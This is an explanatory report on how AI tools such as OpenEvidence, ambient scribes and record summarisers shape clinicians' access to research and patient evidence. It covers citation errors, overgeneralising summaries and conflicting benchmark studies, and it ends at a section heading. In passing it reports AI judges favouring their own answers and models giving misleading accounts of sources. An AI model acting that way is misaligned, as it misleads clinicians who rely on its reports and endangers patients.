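# How AI that stands between clinicians and medical evidence changes their judgement and what they can check

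## Medical evidence, and where AI now stands between it and the clinician

Clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others who treat patients) use two kinds of evidence. Patient evidence is about one person and includes their history, examination, scans, test results and notes. Research evidence is about patients in general and includes trials, observational studies, reviews that pool such studies, and the guidelines that committees write from them. A treatment decision needs both, and a large part of the skill is applying the research to a patient who is never exactly like the people studied.

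AI mediation means that an AI system selects, interprets or summarises some of this evidence before the clinician sees it. Much of this software is clinical decision support, the usual term for programs that give clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), the Digital Medicine Society's landscape report for a meeting of the American Medical Association, reports that AI is already in daily use in imaging, documentation, triage and parts of decision-making. More than 80% of physicians use AI for work, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*, though much of that use is for insurance forms and email.

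### Labels, summaries and written answers

The oldest form of AI mediation is a label or score, such as the words "atrial fibrillation" above a heart tracing, a box around a shadow on a mammogram, or a percentage risk of sepsis. Clinicians can normally still look at the tracing or image itself. Hospitals also use labels to decide which scans a radiologist opens first.

A summary condenses the patient's record. Language models (AI systems trained on text that answer in text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) made such summaries practical, and there was already demand for them. "Every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick,'" the family physician Joel Gordon told a panel in May 2026, the Association of Health Care Journalists reported. An emergency doctor who has never met the patient has minutes to read the chart. Elation Health, which sells a record system to primary care practices,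 now uses Claude to summarize charts. More than 46,000 clinicians use that record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*.

Some AI tools answer a clinician's typed question with a few paragraphs and citations. Most of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. OpenEvidence, an American company, runs the best-known one. It is free to use because advertising and venture capital fund it, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. It is meant to spare clinicians from searching, reading and combining sources themselves. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes it as a dominant platform for decisions at the point of care, and as a sign that doctors often bypass their hospital's IT department to get AI.

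### One patient, with and without AI

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease comes in with palpitations. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, which raises the risk of stroke. She needs an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The kidneys clear some anticoagulants more than others, so the choice of drug and dose depends partly on her kidney function. She weighs 58 kg, and her blood creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly) is 1.7 mg/dL.

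| Step | What the doctor sees without AI | What the doctor sees with AI | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rhythm | The heart tracing | A label, with the tracing below it | A look at the tracing, by someone who can read one |
| Learning her history | Years of notes, letters, drug lists and blood results | A paragraph | Searching the record for whatever the paragraph left out |
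| Estimating stroke risk | A points score, added up by hand from her age, sex and illnesses | A percentage from a model with many inputs | Adding up the points score and comparing; the model's own working is usually out of reach |
| Choosing drug and dose | A guideline, the drug's official label, now and then a trial | A recommendation with links | Opening the links, and judging whether the people in the trial resembled her |
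| Prescribing | An empty order form | A draft order | Having reached a conclusion of one's own to hold it against |

(The contrast in the top row is a little artificial. Machines have printed their own readings on heart tracings for decades.)

Each step relies on the output of the one before. The US label for apixaban, a common anticoagulant, halves the usual dose for patients who meet two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This woman meets the conditions on weight and creatinine, so she should get the half dose. But suppose her record also holds a weight of 64 kg from two years ago, and the summary gives that one. The doctor copies it into her question, and the answer recommends the full dose, with sound reasoning and an accurate citation of the label. The doctor could open every link and find nothing wrong, but weighing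 the patient would reveal the mistake. The Digital Medicine Society says that when AI systems work through several steps in sequence, an early error can carry forward into output that looks coherent but is clinically wrong.

An answer can cite a trial correctly and still leave out that few of its participants were like the patient. Doctors gauge kidney function by creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. ARISTOTLE (2011), the large trial behind apixaban, excluded people with a clearance below 25 ml a minute. This patient's clearance is about 27 by the standard formula, which puts her just inside the limit, where the trial had few participants.

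### Kinds of error, and what good reliance would be

Automation bias is the habit of giving automated output too much weight and neglecting contrary information or failing to look for it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in research on cockpit automation. In simulators, they and their colleagues found pilots acting on false automated warnings and missing events that the automation failed to flag.

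A doctor who prescribes this woman the full dose makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The doctor would make one if the patient had a stomach bleed last year, the summary left it out, and the doctor therefore never asked about it. This error is probably harder to notice afterwards, because nothing on the screen was false.

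Anchoring is a related effect in which a value or answer seen beforehand pulls a person's own judgement towards it. A doctor who reads "low risk, 1%" before making her own estimate will tend to land nearer to 1% than she otherwise would, even if she thinks little of the software. A colleague's guess can have the same effect.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it takes two numbers, how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, and improving one can worsen the other. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice are right, a doctor who accepts all of them is right 90 times but catches none of the errors. A more sceptical colleague catches and corrects eight of the ten errors, but also rejects ten pieces of good advice and gets those cases wrong. She is right 88 times, so her patients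 do slightly worse, even though she is the better doctor by the usual idea of professional vigilance. Finding out whether real clinicians behave like either doctor requires experiments that test both right and wrong advice.

### Epistemic distance

In the case of the wrong weight, the doctor's trouble was that several steps lay between her and the bathroom scales, and nothing on the screen reminded her of them. Epistemic distance is a working name for that: how many steps, and how much effort and skill, separate a clinician from the data behind a claim. The phrase has no settled meaning in medicine. (Philosophers of religion know it from John Hick, who used it for the hiddenness of God.)

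Writers on AI use several related terms. The most established is opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a system arrives at its output. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats opacity as a main reason for the field to exist. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* uses "epistemic asymmetry" for a situation in which the knowledge of both clinicians and patients increasingly depends on AI systems. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) coins "epistemia" for a situation in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and the user has an answer without having done the work of judging.

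Distance is different from opacity. An image model may be opaque, in that nobody can explain why it drew a box around a particular spot on a chest scan, but the distance is short because a radiologist can look at the spot and see a nodule. A risk formula can be simple enough to fit on an index card and still be far from its evidence, if the patient registry behind it is on a server that no clinician will ever query. Distance also depends on who is looking, so the boxed nodule is near for the radiologist but far for the family doctor who ordered the scan.

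For any single output, the practical measure is how much time, skill and access it takes to check that output against its source. AI can reduce some of these requirements. A link to the right paragraph of a drug label saves several minutes of searching, but checking the output still takes the same skill.

### Medicine had intermediaries before

Doctors who inspect the data themselves have always been rare, so they are the wrong baseline for judging AI. A family physician who orders a CT scan generally reads the radiologist's report, not the images. For research, she relies on systematic reviews, in which a team searches for every study of a question, appraises them and combines the results, or on reference works such as UpToDate, whose editors maintain summaries of thousands of clinical topics. Wolters Kluwer (2025), UpToDate's publisher, describes the service as synthesising research so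 that clinicians can decide efficiently and with confidence. Although this is a seller's description, it fairly explains why doctors pay for the service.

Evidence-based medicine, the movement that since the 1990s has sought to base practice on trials and reviews, has long told busy doctors to begin as far from the original data as they can. One of its standard teaching tools is the 6S pyramid, which ranks evidence resources by type and which *Harnessing and Misapplying Artificial Intelligence in Medical Evidence Search* (2025) calls a cornerstone of evidence-based practice. Original studies are at the bottom, summaries and computerised systems are at the top, and students learn to start at the top. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* characterises the movement by its commitment to transparent and verifiable knowledge, so its advice to start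 far from the data relied on somebody being able to inspect the layers in between.

Doctors often looked nothing up. Around 2000, John Ely and colleagues watched 103 family physicians for two half-days each and counted 1,101 questions that came up during care. The physicians pursued 399 of them (36%), spending an average of less than two minutes on each, as Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) recounts. They asked a colleague or opened a book, and used a computer ten times. By 2022, online resources could answer 93% of the questions in a study of 31 generalists, mostly through ready-made summaries, but the search took more than five minutes for 32% of questions, which is too long with a patient waiting. So for many questions, the realistic alternative to an AI answer is a guess from memory.

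### What differs now

The newer systems differ from a radiologist's report or a page of UpToDate in three ways. These differences apply much more to summaries and written answers than to labels, because a fixed version of an image model will usually give the same output for the same scan, and a hospital can test it on thousands of scans before using it.

Thousands of doctors read the same UpToDate page, so if it gives a wrong dose, one of them will eventually report it and the editors will correct it for everyone. A language model writes each answer for one question, such as one about a 72-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.7, and only the doctor who asked reads it. If that doctor misses an error, nobody else is placed to catch it. The model also chooses among sources, which search engines left to the doctor. Search results showed competing sources side by side, which pushed people to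 compare them, whereas a conversational system merges them into one reply. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI in general rather than medicine, describes this as a transfer of epistemic agency from the user to the system.

No named person has read an AI's output before it reaches the clinician. A radiologist signs her report, so the family doctor can in principle ring her and ask how sure she was about the shadow in the left lung, although a radiologist who reads scans overnight for a distant hospital can be very hard to reach. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* lists uncertain authorship and blurred accountability among the threats to trust when primary care uses generative AI. It adds that checking, which used to fall partly on the author, becomes a new task for the clinician.

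Last, the output may not be reproducible, so a colleague who asks the same question next week may get a different answer. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, companies update the models and the document collections they draw on, and small changes in how a doctor phrases a question can change the reply. How much the medical content varies, rather than just the wording, depends on the product and the question, which is a reason to test each tool.

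### How much clinicians use it

The best measurement so far comes from Vishal Patel and colleagues' study of OpenEvidence, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, which analysed the platform's records from January 2024 to June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians, asked it about 271 million questions in that time. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, though the growth rate means little because hardly anyone had tried the product at the start. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a Swiss commentary on the study, notes that 90% of users come back from one month to the next. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their share of the workforce.

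Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that physicians asked the AI platform an average of 37.1 questions per active month, or roughly two per working day. The family physicians Ely observed had nearly eleven questions in the equivalent of a day and pursued about four. The comparison is rough because the doctors and the era differ and the figures cover only one of several AI tools, but it suggests that most questions in practice still do not go to this platform.

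Patel and colleagues used a language model to classify 38.8 million queries by purpose. Of physicians' questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1%, drug information for 14.1% and diagnosis for only 13.9%. A question about which anticoagulant to give a woman with poor kidney function is therefore close to typical. *OpenEvidence* points out that most published evaluations of medical AI instead test diagnosis and examination questions.

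Three of the study's researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company. These ties are probably a modest concern for counts of users and questions, though they would be a serious one if the paper made claims about quality. It makes none, and the researchers did not measure the accuracy of the answers or what happened to patients. They also could not distinguish questions typed with the patient in the room from those typed the evening before, a limitation noted in the journal's accompanying editorial. The records cover only US clinicians. Doctors in Germany and Austria can no longer use the platform, Gesund.at reports, because OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026.

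Depending on specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field. Emergency medicine had the highest share, partly because of how one defines the boundaries of a specialty that treats all kinds of conditions. But surgeons show the pattern too, with 70% of their questions on nonsurgical topics, according to Common Sense Family Doctor. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, counted this pattern among its two main findings in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians can be expected to look up what they do not know, but this also means that they consult the platform most where, as Nonalgorithmic observes, a consultation helps most and a wrong answer is hardest to recognise.

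## What happens to research evidence when AI answers a clinical question

When an AI tool gives a doctor a cited answer, it leaves out nearly all of the medical literature. Any usable answer requires this, and the editors of reference works do it too. But the tool selects evidence in stages, and at most of them the doctor cannot tell what it left out.

### From question to cited answer

Say her patient has stable angina, a predictable chest pain on exertion that comes from a narrowed coronary artery. She asks whether he should have a stent, the small mesh tube that cardiologists use to hold such an artery open. Information can drop out at every step of retrieval-augmented generation, starting with the question. Whatever she leaves out, such as which artery has narrowed, cannot influence the search. She can at least reread what she typed. Many systems then rewrite the question into search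 terms, which she generally does not see. (Authors of a systematic review publish theirs, so that others can rerun the search.)

Developers do much of the work of searching in advance. In the most common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* outlines, they split the source texts into chunks and embed the chunks in a vector space. This means that a model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, and chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a list as well and compares it with the stored ones, typically by cosine similarity:

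cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a chunk. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated.

A paper outside the collection gets no score. In *OpenEvidence*, a review of the platform for Canadian health librarians, Julia Martyniuk and Cara McNeil list its licensing deals as of April 2026: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and a network of American cancer centres. A doctor can look up such deals but cannot easily find out how recent the collection is. Quinnipiac University's library guide gives the currency of OpenEvidence's sources as "unknown", whereas each UpToDate entry shows when its editors last reviewed the literature.

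The system then ranks the chunks and keeps the top few, perhaps ten or twenty. The answer leaves out the rest and gives no sign that they existed. A search of PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, at least shows how many papers matched and lets the user browse further down the list.

Selecting chunks also leaves out parts of the papers that are used. If the selected chunk is the paragraph of a trial report that gives the main result, the list of patients the trial excluded is left out because it is in a different chunk. The doctor can find that list by opening the article, but nothing in the answer prompts her to do so.

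Next, the language model writes its answer from the chunks and from what it learned in training. If eight chunks support stenting and one opposes it, the model may report the disagreement, or it may write a paragraph in favour of stenting that leaves it out. The doctor would then have to read the sources to discover that they disagree. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an essay by the biomedical sciences and business student Alex Knapp, cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which accuracy dropped by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted one another.

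The reference numbers come last. In many systems the model writes them just as it writes any other word, so a number at the end of a sentence is not a record of where the sentence came from. The references are also the part of the output that a doctor can check most easily. OpenEvidence has a button beside each one that opens the abstract, according to Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*.

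### When two new trials contradict forty old papers

Two trials overturned the long-held belief that opening a narrowed artery prevents heart attacks in patients with stable coronary disease. The COURAGE trial (2007) randomly assigned 2,287 of these patients to drugs alone or to drugs plus a procedure to open the artery, nearly always with a stent. Over about four and a half years, 18.5% of the drug group and 19.0% of the stent group died or had a heart attack. ISCHEMIA (2020) tested a similar question in 5,179 patients with more severely reduced blood flow to the heart, and again found no clear reduction in deaths or heart attacks. Stents are still used to treat angina because they relieve it.

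Knapp argues that a retrieval system would have served doctors badly in the years right after COURAGE, because papers in favour of stenting still outnumbered the evidence against it. Cosine similarity measures topic, so an obsolete paper about stents can score as high as a decisive one. As an invented example, suppose that in 2008 a collection held 40 passages that favour stenting and two from COURAGE, all equally similar to the doctor's question, and that the system kept ten of the 42. The chance that it kept neither COURAGE passage is (32 × 31) / (42 × 41), or about 58%. If it kept one, the other nine passages would contradict it.

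Knapp proposes giving extra weight to recent papers, stronger study designs and credible sources. These fixes would help, but each has a drawback. Favouring recent papers also promotes weak new studies. Favouring guidelines works well once committees have rewritten them, but until then it ranks the old advice higher.

She also contrasts the retrieval system with experienced doctors, who can change their minds as soon as they read a new study. This slightly overstates how quickly doctors adapt. They have to read the study first, and cardiologists took time to give up routine stenting.

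It is hard to know how far current products have this problem. One reader of the essay asked OpenEvidence about it and posted the reply, which described the platform as weighting evidence by design and date and pointing out disagreements. But a language model's description of how it was built is poor evidence of how it actually works. Stenting would be too easy a test by now, because guidelines and reviews have long reflected both trials. A better test would use practices that trials overturned in the past few months. There should be enough of them, since Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, whom the essay cites, classed roughly 13% of the articles making claims about medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal* as reversals.

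### Four ways a citation can fail

In October 2026, *JAMA* published an editorial by Rohan Khera, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo and Joseph Ross alongside the study of OpenEvidence's users. They argued that a citation does not validate an answer. As the Swiss commentary *OpenEvidence* summarises their case, the answer may still misinterpret the source, or the finding may not apply to the patient in question. They considered easier access to information the wrong goal and wanted clinicians to become better at understanding, appraising and applying evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a compatible argument about health information for the public, and adds that a list of sources often establishes only whether the sources exist.

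The stent question can go wrong in four ways, and they take different amounts of work to discover.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The answer cites a stent trial that nobody ran | Trying to open it |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | The answer cites ISCHEMIA as proof that stents prevent deaths | Reading the abstract |
| The source supports a narrower claim | The answer cites ISCHEMIA for "stents do not help in coronary disease", though the trial enrolled only stable patients and the procedure eased their angina | Reading the abstract with care |
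| The source does not apply to this patient | The answer reports ISCHEMIA correctly, but the patient has a badly narrowed left main artery, which was a ground for exclusion | Reading the exclusion criteria and knowing the patient's anatomy |

Invented sources have become rare in tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned, about 33 per answer. They confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the references supported the answers.

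Results are worse for longer writing tasks. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shin and colleagues had three general-purpose models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problem references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of these errors were pure inventions. In 77%, the PubMed number was real but belonged to a different article, so a reader who checked only whether the link worked would have missed the error.

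The same experiment suggests that software can catch many faulty references. A checking procedure built on a language model flagged 60 of the 62 in a sample of 270 references. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six AI tools for medical research and found citation hallucination rates between 2.9% and 36.8%. An automatic repair step raised the best system's citation integrity score from 40.0 to 90.9, but a reviewer on PREreview objected that the step confirmed only that the new references existed, not that they were relevant to the claims.

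Human authors also make citation errors, and systematic reviews have found them in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known measurement of whether sources support claims. Their program breaks an answer into single statements and has a language model judge whether the cited pages support each one. Doctors confirmed that its verdicts were reasonable. Across seven models and 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their own sources. When GPT-4o used web search, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The tested models are old. Docs Lounge's *How Accurate Are Large Language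 Models at Citing Medical Literature?* lists GPT-4 with retrieval, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro among them. The newer counts by Lotan's and Shin's groups cannot replace these figures, because those groups checked which paper a reference leads to, not what the paper says.

AI summaries can make broader claims than the research they summarise. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for small shifts in wording, such as "the drug reduced pain in these patients" becoming "the drug reduces pain", or a finding becoming a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models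 as for human experts. Asking the models to be accurate did not help, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although Claude models did comparatively well. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages should not be applied to today's products. Still, a doctor who reads only the summary has no reason to question a shift to the present tense, because most people expect summaries to be written that way.

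The clearest examples of sources that do not fit the patient involve geography. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries put ten common cases to OpenEvidence in mid-2025, each stating their institution and country. They judged 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Yet most references came from the United States and none from the Global South, and the possible diagnoses for a feverish child in Kenya did not include malaria. The statistical comparison between countries is weak because the clinicians who rated the results also wrote the paper and only three of them worked in the United States, but the omission of malaria does not depend on that comparison.

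In *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil report the same tilt toward American sources on cervical screening, for which countries have different rules. Of the 13 references in OpenEvidence's long-form report, 12 were American. When they ran the question again on the same account a month later, they got 23 references, 19 of them American. UpToDate's article had a smaller share of American references, 50 of 74.

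### Tests of OpenEvidence

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of the research up to January 2026, found only eleven evaluations. These consistently found that the platform did not fabricate citations and that it performed best where a clear guideline existed. Its accuracy varied in complicated cases, and some answers misinterpreted sources they had cited accurately. The platform also tended to reinforce doctors' decisions rather than change them. The doctors may already have been right, or the answers may have followed the assumptions in the doctors' questions.

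A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, including the pharmacist Jessica Bergsbaken, looked for such misinterpretations in answers to questions about drugs. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medication and, when asked about managing miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health librarians, describes the paper as addressing inaccurate summaries of sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked. The researchers chose particular drug questions, so their paper shows that errors like these happen but not how often. These errors still matter because nearly half of physicians' questions to the platform concern treatment or drugs.

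OpenEvidence requires proof of a clinical profession for full use, which excludes some people who could look for errors. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes the medical librarian Michelle Kraft, who complains that she is "locked out" and therefore can't assess the tool's sources or the precision of its searches.

### Do clinical tools beat general-purpose models?

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which general-purpose models outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI. Within two weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. Physicians in that study preferred OpenEvidence on a new set of questions called Real-POCQi.

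| | *Nature Medicine* comparison | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Researchers at NYU Langone Health | University researchers planned and analysed it; OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100 that NYU doctors had put to their hospital's version of GPT | 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence |
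| Raters | 12 physicians at one institution, three per answer | 149 physicians in 36 states, each rating questions from their own specialty |
| Task | Score each answer by itself | Choose between two answers |
| Winner | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

The NYU group also used 500 questions from each of two public tests. MedQA consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HealthBench, which OpenAI released, consists of health conversations. OpenEvidence objected to both tests. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, as saying that the general-purpose models had the questions and answers in their training data, while his company had chosen to keep them out of its own. UpToDate's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, said that language models score the HealthBench answers and tend to give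 higher scores to models like themselves.

Both complaints have substance, but neither applies to the 100 private questions. No model could have memorised those questions, and physicians graded the answers without knowing the source of each one. Spichak (2026) interviewed two outside experts for *Generalist Versus Specialist*, and both found that part the most compelling. On those questions, OpenEvidence did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

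OpenEvidence also alleged that the NYU group had asked for access to build a competing product and then concealed this interest, and it called for a retraction. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate's objection was probably stronger. It said that nobody outside the group can repeat the test, because the researchers published only samples of the 100 questions.

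Feng and colleagues released all of their questions, answers and ratings, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has already reused the 620 questions to study how AI judges favour their own answers. Feng and colleagues' main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. On accuracy, for instance, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of pairings, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest about equal, a win difference of about 30 points. Against all three rivals together, OpenEvidence's win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for the quality of its sources. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account. It also led by 14.1 points for accuracy on questions from HealthBench, which suggests that the company's own questions don't fully explain its lead.

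The company's role is not the only reason for caution. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which came last, had the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Raters took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and judge them on five scales, which is too little time to open many references. Doctors in a busy clinic may well spend about two minutes on an answer, so the study is a realistic measure of which answers convince them, but a weaker measure of which answers are true.

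On one of the five scales, raters judged which answer was easier to verify. About two thirds of them had to do this without seeing the citations. Agreement between raters on this scale was close to chance (a kappa of 9%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement). When the citations were visible, OpenEvidence's lead in verifiability rose from 26 to 60 points. Seeing references evidently makes an answer seem checkable. Primary care doctors in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* likewise described checking an AI's references as reassuring.

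The study is also relevant to Bonis's complaint about AI judges. When Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models grade the same pairs, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended slightly in the opposite direction from the physicians'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so the similarity between AI judges and the models they grade cannot fully explain why OpenEvidence lost at NYU.

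A simpler explanation is where the questions came from. Both times real questions were used, the winner was the kind of tool doctors had first typed them into. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Doctors may have learned what each tool handles well and chosen which one to ask accordingly. If so, both results can be right, and there is no general answer to which tool is better.

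ARISE, a research network with members at Stanford, instead measured how often the answers could harm someone. Its test, NOHARM, has more than 1,000 questions from real requests to specialists, with a harm rating for each plausible response. Palmer reports that four clinical tools (from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. Doximity announced that it had beaten OpenEvidence, although the differences among the four tools were too small to be significant. Most of the severe errors were omissions of a critical recommendation, which a citation check would miss because it covers only the statements in the answer.

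NOHARM is probably the best evidence so far that specialised tools are safer, but it depended on the companies' consent. Testing at scale requires an API, which lets a researcher's program submit questions. The NYU group had none and typed in every question by hand. NOHARM's results don't include UpToDate's Expert AI. Nadler said OpenEvidence would grant access case by case, and not for multiple-choice tests. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September the company nevertheless announced the first perfect score on MedQA, the multiple-choice test it had objected to in June, along with three new models for clinicians. All the comparisons above tested earlier versions. Rivals also publish flattering numbers. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) covers research by Doximity in which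 its own dose-checking tool beat general-purpose models.

### Grades for the evidence

In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which gives an answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. This addresses a real weakness, because a fluent paragraph makes a small observational study seem as authoritative as a large trial. The company based EvidenceGrade on GRADE, the method used in World Health Organization guidelines and Cochrane reviews, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), an article that stays close to the company's account.

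People who use GRADE rate how certain the evidence is for each outcome, from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. They lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, contradict one another, give imprecise results or involved patients unlike those in question, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. Much of this takes judgement, so guideline panels publish their reasons beside the rating, and a reader can disagree with a particular reason. But panels are slow, and most everyday questions never reach one. The company argues that a quick automated grade is better than none, which is reasonable if the grades are sound. Neither Pennic nor Palmer reports a comparison of these grades with those of human panels.

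An accurate grade would have been useful to the doctor with the stent question in 2008. An answer in favour of stenting that rested on observational studies should have received a poor grade, which might have prompted her to look for a trial. She could also have checked part of the grade herself, since an abstract normally says whether a study was randomised and how many people took part. But a system can only grade what it has retrieved. If COURAGE fell below the cut-off and a few small, older trials in favour of stenting did not, out-of-date advice could still have received a respectable grade. The grade also could not reflect a narrowed left main artery that she never mentioned.

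Doximity instead has specialist physicians review some of its AI's answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias, through PeerCheck, a system it announced in December 2025. This again puts a qualified reader between the model and the clinician, but only for the answers the specialists review.

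## What happens to the patient's record when AI writes and summarises it

A doctor has to know her patient to use any answer about stents or anticoagulants, and much of what she knows comes from the patient's record. AI now writes new notes in that record and summarises old ones, so she may read an AI summary of notes that AI wrote.

### From conversation to note

An ambient scribe records a consultation through a phone or a microphone in the room. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, which a language model rewrites as a clinical note, usually under standard headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it.

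Information can be lost before the language model starts writing. Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, points out in The Hospitalist that a scribe can document only what someone says aloud. If a doctor feels an enlarged liver and doesn't mention it, the finding never reaches the transcript.

Speech recognition adds its own mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. That error is easy to spot. The cardiologists using the scribe also caught a draft that advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only described past cancer care, which a hurried reader could easily have missed. They still liked the scribe. They made more eye contact with patients and spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit.

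### From a long record to a summary

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system that lets Stanford's clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. The clinician first chooses a time range and the types of data to include, such as notes, medication orders, laboratory results, diagnostic reports, procedure notes and records from other health systems.

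ChatEHR then retrieves the data and chooses a model based on the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the record is too long for the model, ChatEHR splits it into chunks, processes them in parallel and combines the responses into one. It can handle records of up to 20 million tokens this way.

Suppose the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation had a stomach bleed 14 months ago, which matters a great deal when starting an anticoagulant. If her doctor selects only the past year, the model doesn't receive the notes about the bleed. It also wouldn't receive a scanned letter from another hospital that treated her, because ChatEHR did not yet include scanned documents when Shah and colleagues described it. The model has standing instructions to explain when an answer might lie outside the selected period. This helps a doctor who asks about bleeding, but probably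 not one who asks for a general summary.

Splitting the record carries a different risk. One chunk may contain the prescription for a drug and another the decision to stop it, so the system must reconcile the two when it combines the responses. Stanford's team reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and often found events in the wrong order, confused numbers and actions attributed to the wrong person, but did not trace these errors to the splitting.

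ChatEHR also lacked citations, which the team planned to add. Elation's chart summaries already link to their sources in the chart, according to Fierce Healthcare. These links don't direct doctors to findings that the summary left out, such as a bleed.

### How often the text is wrong

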